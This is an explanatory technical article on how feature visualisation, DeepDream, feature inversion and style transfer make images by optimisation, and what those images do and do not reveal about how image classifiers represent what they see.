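# What feature visualisation and style transfer reveal about the visual representations of image classifiers

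## Image classifiers, their activations and images made by optimisation

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "banana" or "dumbbell". Engineers build classifiers to sort photographs, but researchers can also use them to make images. A researcher chooses a response inside the network, then adjusts the pixels of an image a little at a time until the network gives that response. Feature visualisation and its variant DeepDream use this method to make images that strongly excite part of a network. Style transfer uses it to combine the content of one picture with the texture of another. The results are often recognisable and sometimes look like art, which is surprising because nobody trained these networks to draw. Researchers have used the images to draw conclusions about the networks, about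 how far the learned features apply beyond photographs, and about human vision and art, but the evidence for some of these conclusions is much stronger than for others.

### From pixels to class scores

Most of the classifiers discussed here are convolutional networks. A simple example is VGG, which Simonyan and Zisserman built to study the effect of adding layers (*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, 2014). Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all.

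The first layer holds 64 filters. A filter is a small set of weights, here 27 of them, covering a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. To apply it, the network multiplies each number in the patch by its weight, adds the products and a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero. What comes out is an activation. In symbols, filter $k$ at position $p$ gives

$$a_k(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c,\,\delta} w_{k,c,\delta}\; x_c(p+\delta)\Big),$$

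where $c$ runs over the input's colours (or, in later layers, over the previous layer's channels), $\delta$ runs over the nine places in the patch, and $b_k$ is the constant. The network applies the same weights at every position, so each filter yields a whole grid of activations. That grid is a channel. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, call it a feature map and describe it as a filtered version of the input image. A "unit" can mean either a single neuron, which is one filter at one position, or an entire channel.

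Filters in the second layer take input from all 64 channels of the first, so each has 576 weights and can respond to combinations of first-layer features. At five points, VGG shrinks the grids by keeping only the largest activation in each 2 by 2 block. This reduces their side length from 224 to 7, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 512. Two stacked layers of 3 by 3 filters cover 5 by 5 pixels of the image and three cover 7 by 7, but shrinking the grids enlarges this area much faster than stacking layers does. Deep units therefore respond to large regions of the image, though with less precision about where things are. Three final layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before, turn the last grids into 1,000 class scores $S_c$. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c}/\sum_k e^{S_k}$.

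Two other designs recur in this research. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced Inception, which runs filters of several sizes side by side within a layer and joins their outputs. Its best-known version, GoogLeNet, has 22 layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, which adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. This let the researchers train networks of up to 152 layers.

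*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the Google blog post that introduced DeepDream, gives roughly the usual account of what the layers do. Early layers respond to edges and corners, intermediate layers to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the final layers to whole buildings or trees. This is fine as a rough guide, but it can't serve as an independent check on the images that feature visualisation produces, because those images are part of the evidence for it.

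### What training on ImageNet asks for

VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet were all trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that most classifiers use, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories, with 732 to 1,300 in each. The organisers collected candidate photographs from Flickr and search engines, then paid online workers to confirm that each one contained the named object. Each photograph has one label.

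The list of categories is weighted towards dogs, with 120 breeds, because the organisers wanted to test fine distinctions. Szegedy and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, separate categories that most people would struggle to tell apart. A network that does well on this list has to recognise small differences in fur, ears and snouts.

Classifiers are trained only to give the right label. Training doesn't require them to count legs, judge whether a face is symmetrical or produce a picture. Evans (2019) points out in *Sensory Optimization*, an article on neural networks and the cognitive science of art, that one can tell zebras from horses by looking for stripes, without being able to picture a zebra. It is therefore an empirical question how much of an object's appearance a classifier learns beyond the minimum needed for labelling.

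Improvements in accuracy don't show how an image classifier works. In 2012 a convolutional network cut the error rate on the ImageNet challenge to 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up, but Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that there was still little insight into how such models worked. By 2015 a group of ResNets working together had an error rate of 3.57%, counting an error whenever the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses.

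### One gradient, two uses

Training and image-making use the same piece of calculus. For a given photograph $x$ with label $y$, let the loss $L$ be $-\log P_y$, which is small when the network gives the right label a high probability. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how $L$ would change with a slight change in each weight, and training then moves every weight a small step in the helpful direction:

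$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L(\theta, x, y)}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights (144 million in the largest VGG) and $\eta$ sets the step size. Simonyan and Zisserman repeated this update 370,000 times, averaging over 256 photographs each time. Training one network took two to three weeks on four graphics processors.

To make an image instead, one holds $\theta$ at its trained value and differentiates with respect to $x$:

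$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(\theta, x)}{\partial x},$$

where $a$ is whatever response the researcher wants more of. If $a$ is the score for "banana", the gradient gives, for each of the 150,528 numbers in the image, how much the banana score would rise if that number rose slightly. The researcher nudges all of them, recomputes and repeats. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, state the relation plainly: the procedure resembles training, except that the optimisation acts on the input image while the weights stay fixed. What they maximised was $S_c(x) - \lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$, the class score minus a penalty on extreme pixel values.

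Optimisation leaves the network unchanged, and the resulting image depends on the network, the chosen target, the starting image and any constraint the researcher imposes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that without a constraint the result is mostly noise and fine-grained nonsense, even though the network responds to it strongly. Researchers therefore add a regulariser, a constraint or penalty that suppresses noise or keeps the image close to natural images. Every recognisable picture in this literature is a product of both a network and a regulariser, so before treating a picture of a banana as evidence of what the network has learned about bananas, one has to ask how much of it came from the regulariser.

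Making images by optimisation predates the networks that made it famous. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues searched for the input of fixed size that most excites a given unit. They used small networks that had learned, without labels, from handwritten digits and from patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. Nine random starting points mostly led to the same pattern, which surprised them because the search could have had several peaks. Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet classifiers in 2013. DeepDream followed in June 2015 and amplifies the activations of a whole layer in an existing picture. Style transfer, introduced in August 2015, matches the activations of one picture and the texture statistics of another.

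### Sensory optimisation

Evans brought the two lines of work under one name, sensory optimisation, and gave it three properties:

1. The process creates images by local optimisation, so as to cause a certain pattern of activation in a visual recognition system.
2. The images are superstimuli: they activate features of the system more strongly than its training images do.
3. The images transcribe, meaning that they are in a different physical medium and style from the training images.

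"Local" means that each step makes a small improvement to the current image without searching all possible images, so the final image can depend on the starting one. "Superstimulus" is a term from research on animal behaviour for an artificial input that triggers a stronger response than the natural thing does. In principle, this is easy to check in a network by comparing a unit's activation on the optimised image with its highest activation on the training photographs. Transcription is the property most specific to art. A woodcut is flat, still and black and white, while human vision is more like binocular colour video, yet the carver can still make a hand or cat recognisable.

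Strictly, neither method has all three properties. Feature visualisation makes images in the same format as the training photographs, so it doesn't transcribe. Style transfer is designed to match the activations that other pictures produce, not to exceed them. The two combined fit the full definition, as in "A Starry Night in Fargo", an image Evans made with DeepDream and style transfer. The definition deliberately doesn't require the "visual recognition system" to be artificial, since Evans goes on to propose that human artists do something similar by trial and error.

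A network trained on photographs is useful here mainly because it has learned from almost no art. Anyone can choose a network's training set, whereas it would be hard to raise a child without any pictures. If a network trained on almost no art can still be used to make art-like images, that is at least a hint that making them does not require a special faculty or a learned visual code. Evans leaves out networks trained to generate images for the same reason, since some of them learned from art and all of them learned to make pictures.

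The deprivation is imperfect because some photographs in ImageNet's book and jigsaw puzzle categories contain artwork, although the label "jigsaw puzzle" doesn't identify what the puzzle depicts. The photographs themselves are a more serious problem, because people frame and process them so that others can read them easily. Evans concedes that they are arguably "one step on the road towards art". A network trained on them therefore learns from images in which people have already done much of the picture-making.

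### Three claims that need different evidence

Writing about these images often conflates three claims. The first is only about the network, and says that a picture optimised for a unit shows what the unit responds to. The second is that features learned from photographs carry over to paintings, drawings and other kinds of image. The third and most ambitious is that the network can stand in for human vision, so that a finding about the network is also a finding about people.

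In one short paper, Gatys and colleagues move from a result about VGG to a suggestion about human vision. They report that VGG's representations of content and style are separable enough to vary one while holding the other roughly fixed. They demonstrate this by rendering a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront in the manner of Turner, van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky, which suggests that features learned from photographs capture something about paintings. They then note that their style measure relies on a computation like one found in the brain's primary visual cortex, and suggest that the human ability to create and enjoy art might be "a preeminent signature of the powerful inference capabilities of our visual system". The synthesised pictures are good evidence that content and style are separable in VGG, though Gatys and colleagues caution that the separation is never complete.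 The pictures are very weak evidence about human vision, because they show only that the results look right to human viewers, which is compatible with many accounts of how human vision works.

One of these claims can also be true when another is false. A unit that responds to fur might have an accurate visualisation but be useless for recognising a line drawing of a dog. A network might label drawings correctly by relying on cues that no person uses.

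Looking at generated images is not enough to establish even a claim about the network alone. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images for "dumbbell", the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The images support the view that arms raise the dumbbell score, but finding out whether the network would fail to recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor requires testing it on images of such dumbbells.

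Inspecting visualisations mostly produces hypotheses. Removing a unit or altering its weights can test whether the unit does what its picture suggests. Tests with human participants can measure whether seeing the picture helps people predict which ordinary photographs will excite the unit. Mathematical results can set limits on what any visualisation could guarantee.

The natural way to test the claim about reach is to give the network paintings and drawings that nobody optimised for it and count the correct labels. Style transfer alone can't test this, because an image optimised to produce a certain activation will produce it by construction. Evans recognises this problem and replies that people also recognise the content of the fused images. This is some evidence for the claim, since people wouldn't recognise anything in an image that merely exploited a quirk of the network. Cue-conflict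 images, which have the shape of one category and the texture of another, can show whether the network relies on shape or texture when it gives a label.

Testing the claim about human vision requires comparing networks with people or animals. Researchers can check whether networks and people make the same mistakes, or whether activity in a network predicts activity in a brain. They can also show people model metamers, which are synthetic images that produce nearly the same activations as a given photograph at some stage of a network. If people can't recognise the object in a metamer, then the network and the human visual system discard different information, even if they often agree on the label.

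## Images that excite a chosen part of the network

The target of feature visualisation can be any number that one can compute from the activations and differentiate. Call it $s(x)$ for an image $x$. *Feature Visualization* covers the usual choices:

| Target | Quantity to increase |
|---|---|
| One neuron | $a_k(p)$, the activation of filter $k$ at position $p$ |
| One channel | $\sum_p a_k(p)$, the same filter summed over all positions |
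| One class | $S_c$, the score for category $c$ before the softmax |
| One direction | $\sum_p \sum_k v_k\,a_k(p)$, a mixture of channels with weights $v_k$ |
| A whole layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_p \sum_k a_k(p)^2$ |

The aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} s(x),$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of permitted images. Starting from random noise or a photograph, the program climbs by the usual small steps, $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\partial s/\partial x$. If a step leads outside $\mathcal{X}$, the program brings the image back in before taking the next one.

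The number of optimisation steps is mostly convention. *Feature Visualization* (2017) used 2,560, while *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000. The images in the 2017 article were still improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so they are not true maxima.

To visualise a class, researchers usually maximise its score rather than its softmax probability, because scores give better-looking images. The standard explanation is that the probability of "banana" can go up when the other 999 scores fall, as well as when the banana score rises, and an image that lowers the other scores need not look like a banana. *Feature Visualization* offers another explanation, that the softmax is harder to optimise through.

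### A unit with two inputs

Suppose a unit takes in only two numbers and computes $s(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$. With no limit on the input there is no best one, because doubling the input doubles the activation. So allow only inputs of length at most 1, meaning $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1$. The gradient is $(3,4)$ everywhere, and the best permitted input points the same way:

$$x^* = \frac{(3,4)}{5} = (0.6,\ 0.8), \qquad s(x^*) = 3(0.6) + 4(0.8) = 5.$$

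Gradient ascent approaches this maximum quickly. Starting from $(1,0)$, where the activation is 3, one step with $\eta = 0.1$ leads to $(1.3, 0.4)$. Shrinking that back to length 1 gives about $(0.96, 0.29)$ and an activation of 4.04. Another step, again followed by shrinking to length 1, raises the activation to 4.56.

Now suppose that in practice the unit receives only the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, because the two features it combines never occur in the same photograph. Those inputs give activations of 3 and 4. The optimum, $(0.6, 0.8)$, gives a higher activation than either, but no photograph resembles it. Someone who saw only the optimum would have the right idea of the unit's weights but would misjudge what normally activates it.

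Image classifiers aren't linear, but the gap between a unit's strongest possible response and its ordinary responses tends to widen as inputs get larger. If a linear unit gave equal weight to all 150,528 numbers in a VGG image, the best input would excite it about 388 times as strongly ($\sqrt{150{,}528}$) as an input of the same length with one positive number and zeros elsewhere.

### Why the unconstrained result is noise

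Unconstrained optimisation produces noise partly because changes too small to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large change in activation, and nothing in the objective rewards looking like an object. *Feature Visualization* links these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that such patterns are less common in adversarially trained networks.

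The architecture also contributes, because layers that shrink their grid pass the gradient back unevenly. In VGG, for example, the gradient passes back only through the largest activation in each 2 by 2 block. This leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which gradient ascent copies into the image. The explanation is incomplete, as the 2017 article notes.

Researchers therefore maximise $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where the regulariser $R$ is large for images they consider unnatural. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this amounts to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{s(x)-\lambda R(x)}$. The regulariser then acts as an assumption about what images are like.

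The effect of that assumption can be hard to spot, because an image can still produce a high activation after the regulariser has distorted the feature. Suppose the two-input unit's inputs are neighbouring pixels, and a smoothness penalty is strong enough to make them equal. The best input is then about $(0.71, 0.71)$, with an activation of 4.95. The activation is 1% lower than without the penalty, but the input no longer shows that the second weight is larger.

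### Remedies and what they cost

**Smoothness.** The simplest regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. For a greyscale image, the total variation is

$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2}.$$

Blurring the image at each step has a similar effect. Noise has a very high total variation, but edges and fine texture raise it too, so a strong penalty removes them along with the noise. This is a poor trade-off when many of the units being studied respond to edges and fine texture.

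**Jitter and rotation.** A program can also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, which amounts to maximising the average of $s(\tau(x))$ over random transformations $\tau$. *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Under such changes, a noise pattern that relies on exact pixel alignment loses its effect on the network, but a drawing of an eye does not.

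But the transformations greatly reduce how strongly the image activates the unit. Fel and colleagues measured this on FlexiViT, a vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and passes information between all of them). The average class score was 12.4 without the transformations and 3.22 with them. The transformations should also obscure any real sensitivity the unit has to exact angle or position.

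**Fourier parameterisation.** The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the whole picture, and high frequencies are differences between adjacent pixels. In this approach the program adjusts the wave coefficients $z$ instead of the pixels and recovers the image as

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z),$$

where $w$ boosts the low frequencies, which dominate natural photographs. The version in *Feature Visualization* also removes the usual correlations between colours. The search can still reach any image, so in principle the best image is the same as before, but the climb now moves fastest through smooth changes. The article leaves open whether the new coordinates only speed up the climb or also steer it towards different peaks. If they steer it, they act as an assumption about images without looking like one.

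Reports differ on how well this works in deeper networks. Fel and colleagues found that Fourier images made for a vision transformer had far more high-frequency energy than photographs, and they say the method fails on modern architectures however many transformations one adds. But Zhu and Cangelosi used a Fourier method with random transformations on ResNet50V2 and a transformer, and report red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". They judged the images by eye, knowing the class names. They describe the transformer's images as diffuse, without clear boundaries, and attribute this to the way transformers combine information across the whole image. An equally possible explanation is that the method works less well on transformers.

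**A fixed magnitude spectrum.** Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO, the magnitude-constrained optimisation of Fel and colleagues, fixes every magnitude at its average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|.$$

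The optimiser can still change the phase, which is what people mainly use to recognise objects. It can no longer concentrate energy in high frequencies, and the method needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

MACO images of ResNetV2's classes also transferred better to other networks. VGG16 labelled 90% of them correctly, compared with 20% of the older Fourier images. In a study with 174 participants, those who saw MACO images were better at predicting which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would excite an output unit more. The older images gave no significant advantage over seeing no visualisation.

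The constraint has drawbacks, though. On FlexiViT, removing the crops and noise raised the class score from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images less like photographs. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that if a network relied on an unusual mix of frequencies, showing this might require an image that MACO rules out. Even the good transfer results have a downside, because an image that suits many classifiers may leave out what is peculiar to one.

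**Learned priors.** The strongest regularisers are networks trained to produce images. The researcher maximises $s(G(z))$ over the input $z$ of a generator $G$, which limits the search to images $G$ can produce. The results can look like photographs, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear which network a detail came from. Suppose a classifier responds only to a yellow curve, and the generator has learned that yellow curves belong to bananas. The picture will show a whole banana, and the viewer will wrongly conclude that the classifier represents the whole fruit.

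Zhou and colleagues propose giving up the search for a single best image. Their method, EnergyDPS, draws samples from the distribution

$$q_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour images that excite the feature. Of all the distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

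If nine-tenths of the two-input unit's ordinary inputs are $(1,0)$ and the rest are $(0,1)$, the share of $(0,1)$ rises from 10% to 23% with $\beta = 1$ and to 69% with $\beta = 3$. The optimum $(0.6, 0.8)$ never appears because it is not one of the ordinary inputs.

Nobody can write down $p$ for photographs, so EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model, a network that makes images by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates the finished image, computes which changes would raise the feature's activation, and shifts the sample slightly in that direction.

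Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 directions in the activations of DINOv3, a vision network trained without category labels. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS scored much higher than MACO, averaging 2.92 against 1.92 at similar levels of activation. But a diffusion model tends to make clear pictures whatever the feature, and the ratings don't test whether a rater's description would predict which photographs excite the feature. Zhou and colleagues accept that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns the network relies on. EnergyDPS is also slower than optimisation and needs more memory.

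### DeepDream

DeepDream's target is the sum of a layer's squared activations. Squaring matters because of what it does to the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\sum_{p,k} a_k(p)^2 = 2\sum_{p,k} a_k(p)\,\frac{\partial a_k(p)}{\partial x}.$$

Each activation influences the next step in proportion to its current size. A neuron with an activation of 3 has three times the influence of one with an activation of 1, so whatever the layer already responds to tends to grow stronger. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe the resulting feedback loop with the example of a cloud that slightly resembles a bird. The first pass makes the cloud more bird-like, which strengthens the response on the next pass, until a detailed bird appears.

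Exciting a lower layer adds strokes and simple ornament, while exciting a higher layer adds complex features or whole objects. The additions also depend on the starting picture. In the 2015 examples, towers and pagodas grew along horizons, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. The researchers produced an endless stream of such images, even starting from noise, by zooming in a little after each round and feeding the result back in.

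DeepDream gives a rough sense of how abstract a layer's features are, but it is a poor way to study a single feature because every channel in the layer contributes to the picture. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) contrasts DeepDream with later work that visualised neurons individually.

### From edges to parts of objects

Visualisations of individual channels in GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, change steadily with depth. *Feature Visualization* shows edges in the earliest layers, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. Google lists detectors for buttons, patches of cloth and buildings among the neurons in the middle of the network. Zhu and Cangelosi found a similar order in MobileNet, a much smaller network, with edges and fine gradients first, then honeycombs, grids and spirals, and then fur, eyes and flower-like shapes.

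Some of this progression follows from the architecture. A first-layer filter in VGG covers 3 by 3 pixels, so its visualisation couldn't show a dog's head whatever the network had learned. Deep units cover a larger area, but that alone doesn't explain why they respond more strongly to eyes and fur than to, say, large arrangements of stripes, so this difference is evidence about training.

People name these features by looking at the pictures, and a single picture can mislead them. The image optimised for one GoogLeNet channel resembled the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. *Feature Visualization* describes optimising several images together, with an extra term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The channel seemed to respond mostly to fur texture. Photographs that excited it broadly confirmed this, including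 one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

This technique has a cost of its own, since the pressure to be different can add irrelevant details, including eyes.

### Units with several meanings

Diverse images also revealed units that no single description fits. One GoogLeNet unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. An image optimised for such a unit may combine its triggers into something that never occurs, as with the two-input unit, or show only one of them.

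One proposed explanation is superposition, the idea that networks store features as combinations of channels. A layer with $n$ channels has at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore represent more features than it has channels, though the features would interfere with one another somewhat. If so, single channels are often the wrong thing to visualise.

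Visualising a direction is no harder than visualising a channel. In *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black and white mosaic. But it is hard to know which directions to pick, and in 2017 there was hardly any principled way to choose. Random directions often looked meaningful, though less often than single neurons, and the article's published examples were hand-picked. A simple option is to visualise a group of relevant neurons by summing their activations, as *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) does with MACO.

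Sparse autoencoders have since become a popular way of finding directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation vector $a$ from a long list of possible directions $d_i$, using only a few at a time:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i \text{ at or near zero.}$$

Each $f_i$ is the activation of one learned feature, and a researcher can maximise it like any other target.

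Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of GoogLeNet. Earlier work had found neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations, but no neurons for some orientations. Several of the autoencoder's features responded to curves at those missing orientations. The autoencoder also split a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. The third feature shrank as Gorton raised the penalty that forces most features to zero, so what counts as a feature depends partly on how one trains the autoencoder. Gorton calls this a very early report and offers examples without a systematic test.

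*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) visualised autoencoder features in the last layers of ResNet-18, using random transformations and penalties on total variation and large pixel values. For one feature, circular shapes emerged from the noise and then took on the dimpled texture of golf balls. The result is very clean, but the network sorted photographs into only ten categories, one of which was golf balls. On a dataset of 100 categories, the classes shared more features.

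The alternative is to begin with a concept and look for its direction. For each of 148 concepts, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, ran 50 photographs containing the concept and 50 without it through ResNet50, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's weights give the concept's direction. The classifiers averaged 81% accuracy on new photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

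They then trained a second set of classifiers, replacing the photographs of each concept with ones that lacked it but that the first classifier had mistaken for it. These classifiers averaged 74% accuracy, so most of the accuracy above chance could come from things that tend to appear with the concept. Activation maximisation helped to identify these things. The image it produced for the "car" direction contained road and vegetation, and both became much less prominent when the researchers removed the component that the two directions shared.

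### What looking at the images can establish

An optimised image shows that a particular pattern is enough to excite a unit, which can be checked by running the image through the network. When a photograph excites the unit, anything in it might be responsible. *Feature Visualization* argues on these grounds that optimisation separates causes from mere correlates. The argument is reasonable provided the detail in question didn't come from the regulariser.

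The optimised image doesn't show that the pattern is necessary to excite the unit, or that ordinary photographs excite it for the same reason. It also shows only one end of the unit's range, so Gorton examined photographs from ten bands of activation, from zero to the maximum, alongside the optimised images.

Inspecting visualisations is a good way to find surprises, such as the road in the "car" image, but finding none is weak evidence that there are none. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their "building" direction often relied on the upper corners of the photograph, possibly as a cue for sky. This was visible in maps of the image regions that contributed to the classification, but not readily in other kinds of visualisation.

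Readers also can't tell how typical the images are if a researcher shows only the most striking ones. *Feature Visualization* deals with this problem for GoogLeNet by publishing an image for every channel.

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), Gustav, Wolf and colleagues tested whether viewers agree on what they see by asking four pathologists to sort images into nine types of tissue. Their agreement on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.75 for real scans but 0.31 for images optimised for each type. Most published visualisations appear next to the name of the class, which makes them look more recognisable.

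Like optimised images, photographs that strongly excite a feature can be ambiguous. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found pairs of autoencoder features that respond to nearly the same regions of the same photographs, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. To tell such features apart, they turned a feature up or down in the network's representation of a photograph, then used a separate decoder to convert the result back into an image.

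In one test of this evidence, a language model predicted which of two new photographs would excite a feature more. For DINOv3 features on bird photographs, it was right 66.3% of the time after seeing the photographs that excite the feature most. Adding the altered images raised its accuracy to 68.2%, adding photographs that barely excite the feature raised it to 73.0%, and adding both raised it to 74.8%. On ImageNet, the altered images slightly reduced accuracy when the model already had both kinds of photograph. Most of the improvement came from the photographs that barely excite the feature, which provide a contrast that a single optimised image lacks.

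## Style transfer and what its two losses measure

Style transfer adjusts an image's pixels to match the content of one picture and the style of another. It does this by reducing two losses, numbers that measure how far the image is from each target.

Style transfer combines the older techniques of reconstructing an image from the activations of one layer and generating more of a texture from an example. Both techniques are informative about networks even when they aren't used to make art.

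### Reconstructing a photograph from one layer

Suppose someone runs a photograph $x_0$ through a network, writes down the activations $\Phi(x_0)$ at one layer and throws the photograph away. Feature inversion is the attempt to get it back. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from noise and minimised

$$\frac{\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_0)\rVert^2}{\lVert\Phi(x_0)\rVert^2}+\lambda R(x),$$

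where the regulariser $R$ penalises extreme pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. They inverted every layer of a close copy of the network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012, using 100 photographs from outside its training set.

The first few layers were almost fully invertible. Images reconstructed from any of the convolutional layers looked photographic, though they became fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers contained parts like those in the original, but arranged differently. For example, reconstructions of a flamingo photograph from the deepest layers showed several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes.

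At the last layer, the activations of the reconstruction differed from those of the photograph by only 8.5% of the typical distance between two photographs. Many different images produce nearly the same 1,000 class scores, so it is easy to find one of them, and the low error doesn't show that the layer preserves the photograph. Reducing the smoothness penalty to a hundredth of its strength lowered the error to 5.3%, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that with a much weaker penalty the reconstructions barely resembled natural images. As with feature visualisation, much of what looks photographic in these pictures comes from the regulariser.

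Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images from a classifier's representations. It recovered colours and rough contours from high layers and even from the predicted class probabilities. A trained inverter can fill in what usually accompanies a class, so its reconstructions are weaker evidence that a layer retained any particular detail, but they suggest that deep layers retain some information about appearance as well as identity.

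Style transfer takes its content loss from this work. Let $a_i(p)$ be the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$ for the image under construction, and $c_i(p)$ the same activation for the photograph. Then

$$L_{\text{content}}=\tfrac12\sum_{i,p}\big(a_i(p)-c_i(p)\big)^2 .$$

The comparison is position by position, so the loss rises if an object moves. The choice of layer determines how much else must match the photograph. In VGG-19, the 19-layer version of VGG, Gatys and colleagues found that matching low layers reproduces the pixels almost exactly, whereas matching high layers preserves objects and their arrangement but lets the pixels vary fairly freely. They define the content of the image as its high-layer activations, which is a rather broad definition because it covers whatever those layers retain.

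### Texture as a table of coincidences

In this literature, a texture is a pattern whose statistics are the same everywhere, such as gravel or bark. The vision scientist Béla Julesz conjectured that pixel statistics alone could define a texture, so that any two images with the same statistics would look like the same texture. Later models computed the statistics from the responses of filters resembling cells in the early visual system. The best of these models, by Portilla and Simoncelli, used a hand-picked set of statistics.

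Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the filters with the channels of VGG-19 and the hand-picked set with a single kind of statistic, the Gram matrix:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_p a_i(p)\,a_j(p).$$

A layer with $N$ channels has an $N$ by $N$ Gram matrix, whatever the size of the image. Each entry is the product of two channels' activations, summed over all positions.

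A small case shows what this retains. Take a layer with two channels, one responding to horizontal strokes and the other to vertical strokes, and four positions in a row. In a picture where the two kinds of stroke alternate, the channels might be $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$. Multiplying the first channel by itself and summing gives $1+0+1+0=2$. The second also gives 2, and the product of the two is 0 at every position:

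$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now shuffle the positions, moving both channels together, so that the horizontal strokes are all on the left and the vertical ones on the right. The channels become $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, and $G$ is exactly the same. But if the strokes cross, so that both channels are $(1,0,1,0)$, then

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal of the Gram matrix therefore records how strongly each channel responds overall, and the other entries record which features occur in the same place, regardless of where in the image that is. For example, cross-hatching has a different Gram matrix from separate patches of strokes in each direction, but rearranging those patches doesn't change the matrix.

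To make a texture, the program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the Gram matrices match those of the example, $T$. With $N_l$ channels and $M_l$ positions in layer $l$, the loss is

$$E_l=\frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(G^l_{ij}-T^l_{ij}\big)^2,\qquad L_{\text{style}}=\sum_l w_l E_l ,$$

where $w_l$ sets the weight of each layer. Compare the two losses on the example above, with alternating strokes as the target. The shuffled picture and the cross-hatched one both have a content loss of 2, because four of the eight activations are wrong in each. The shuffled picture has a style loss of 0 and the cross-hatched one a style loss of $8/256$, or about 0.03.

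Berger and Memisevic (2016), in *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation*, tested what the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix contribute by matching only the diagonal. Parts of different objects then blended together. Matching the whole matrix kept locally related features together.

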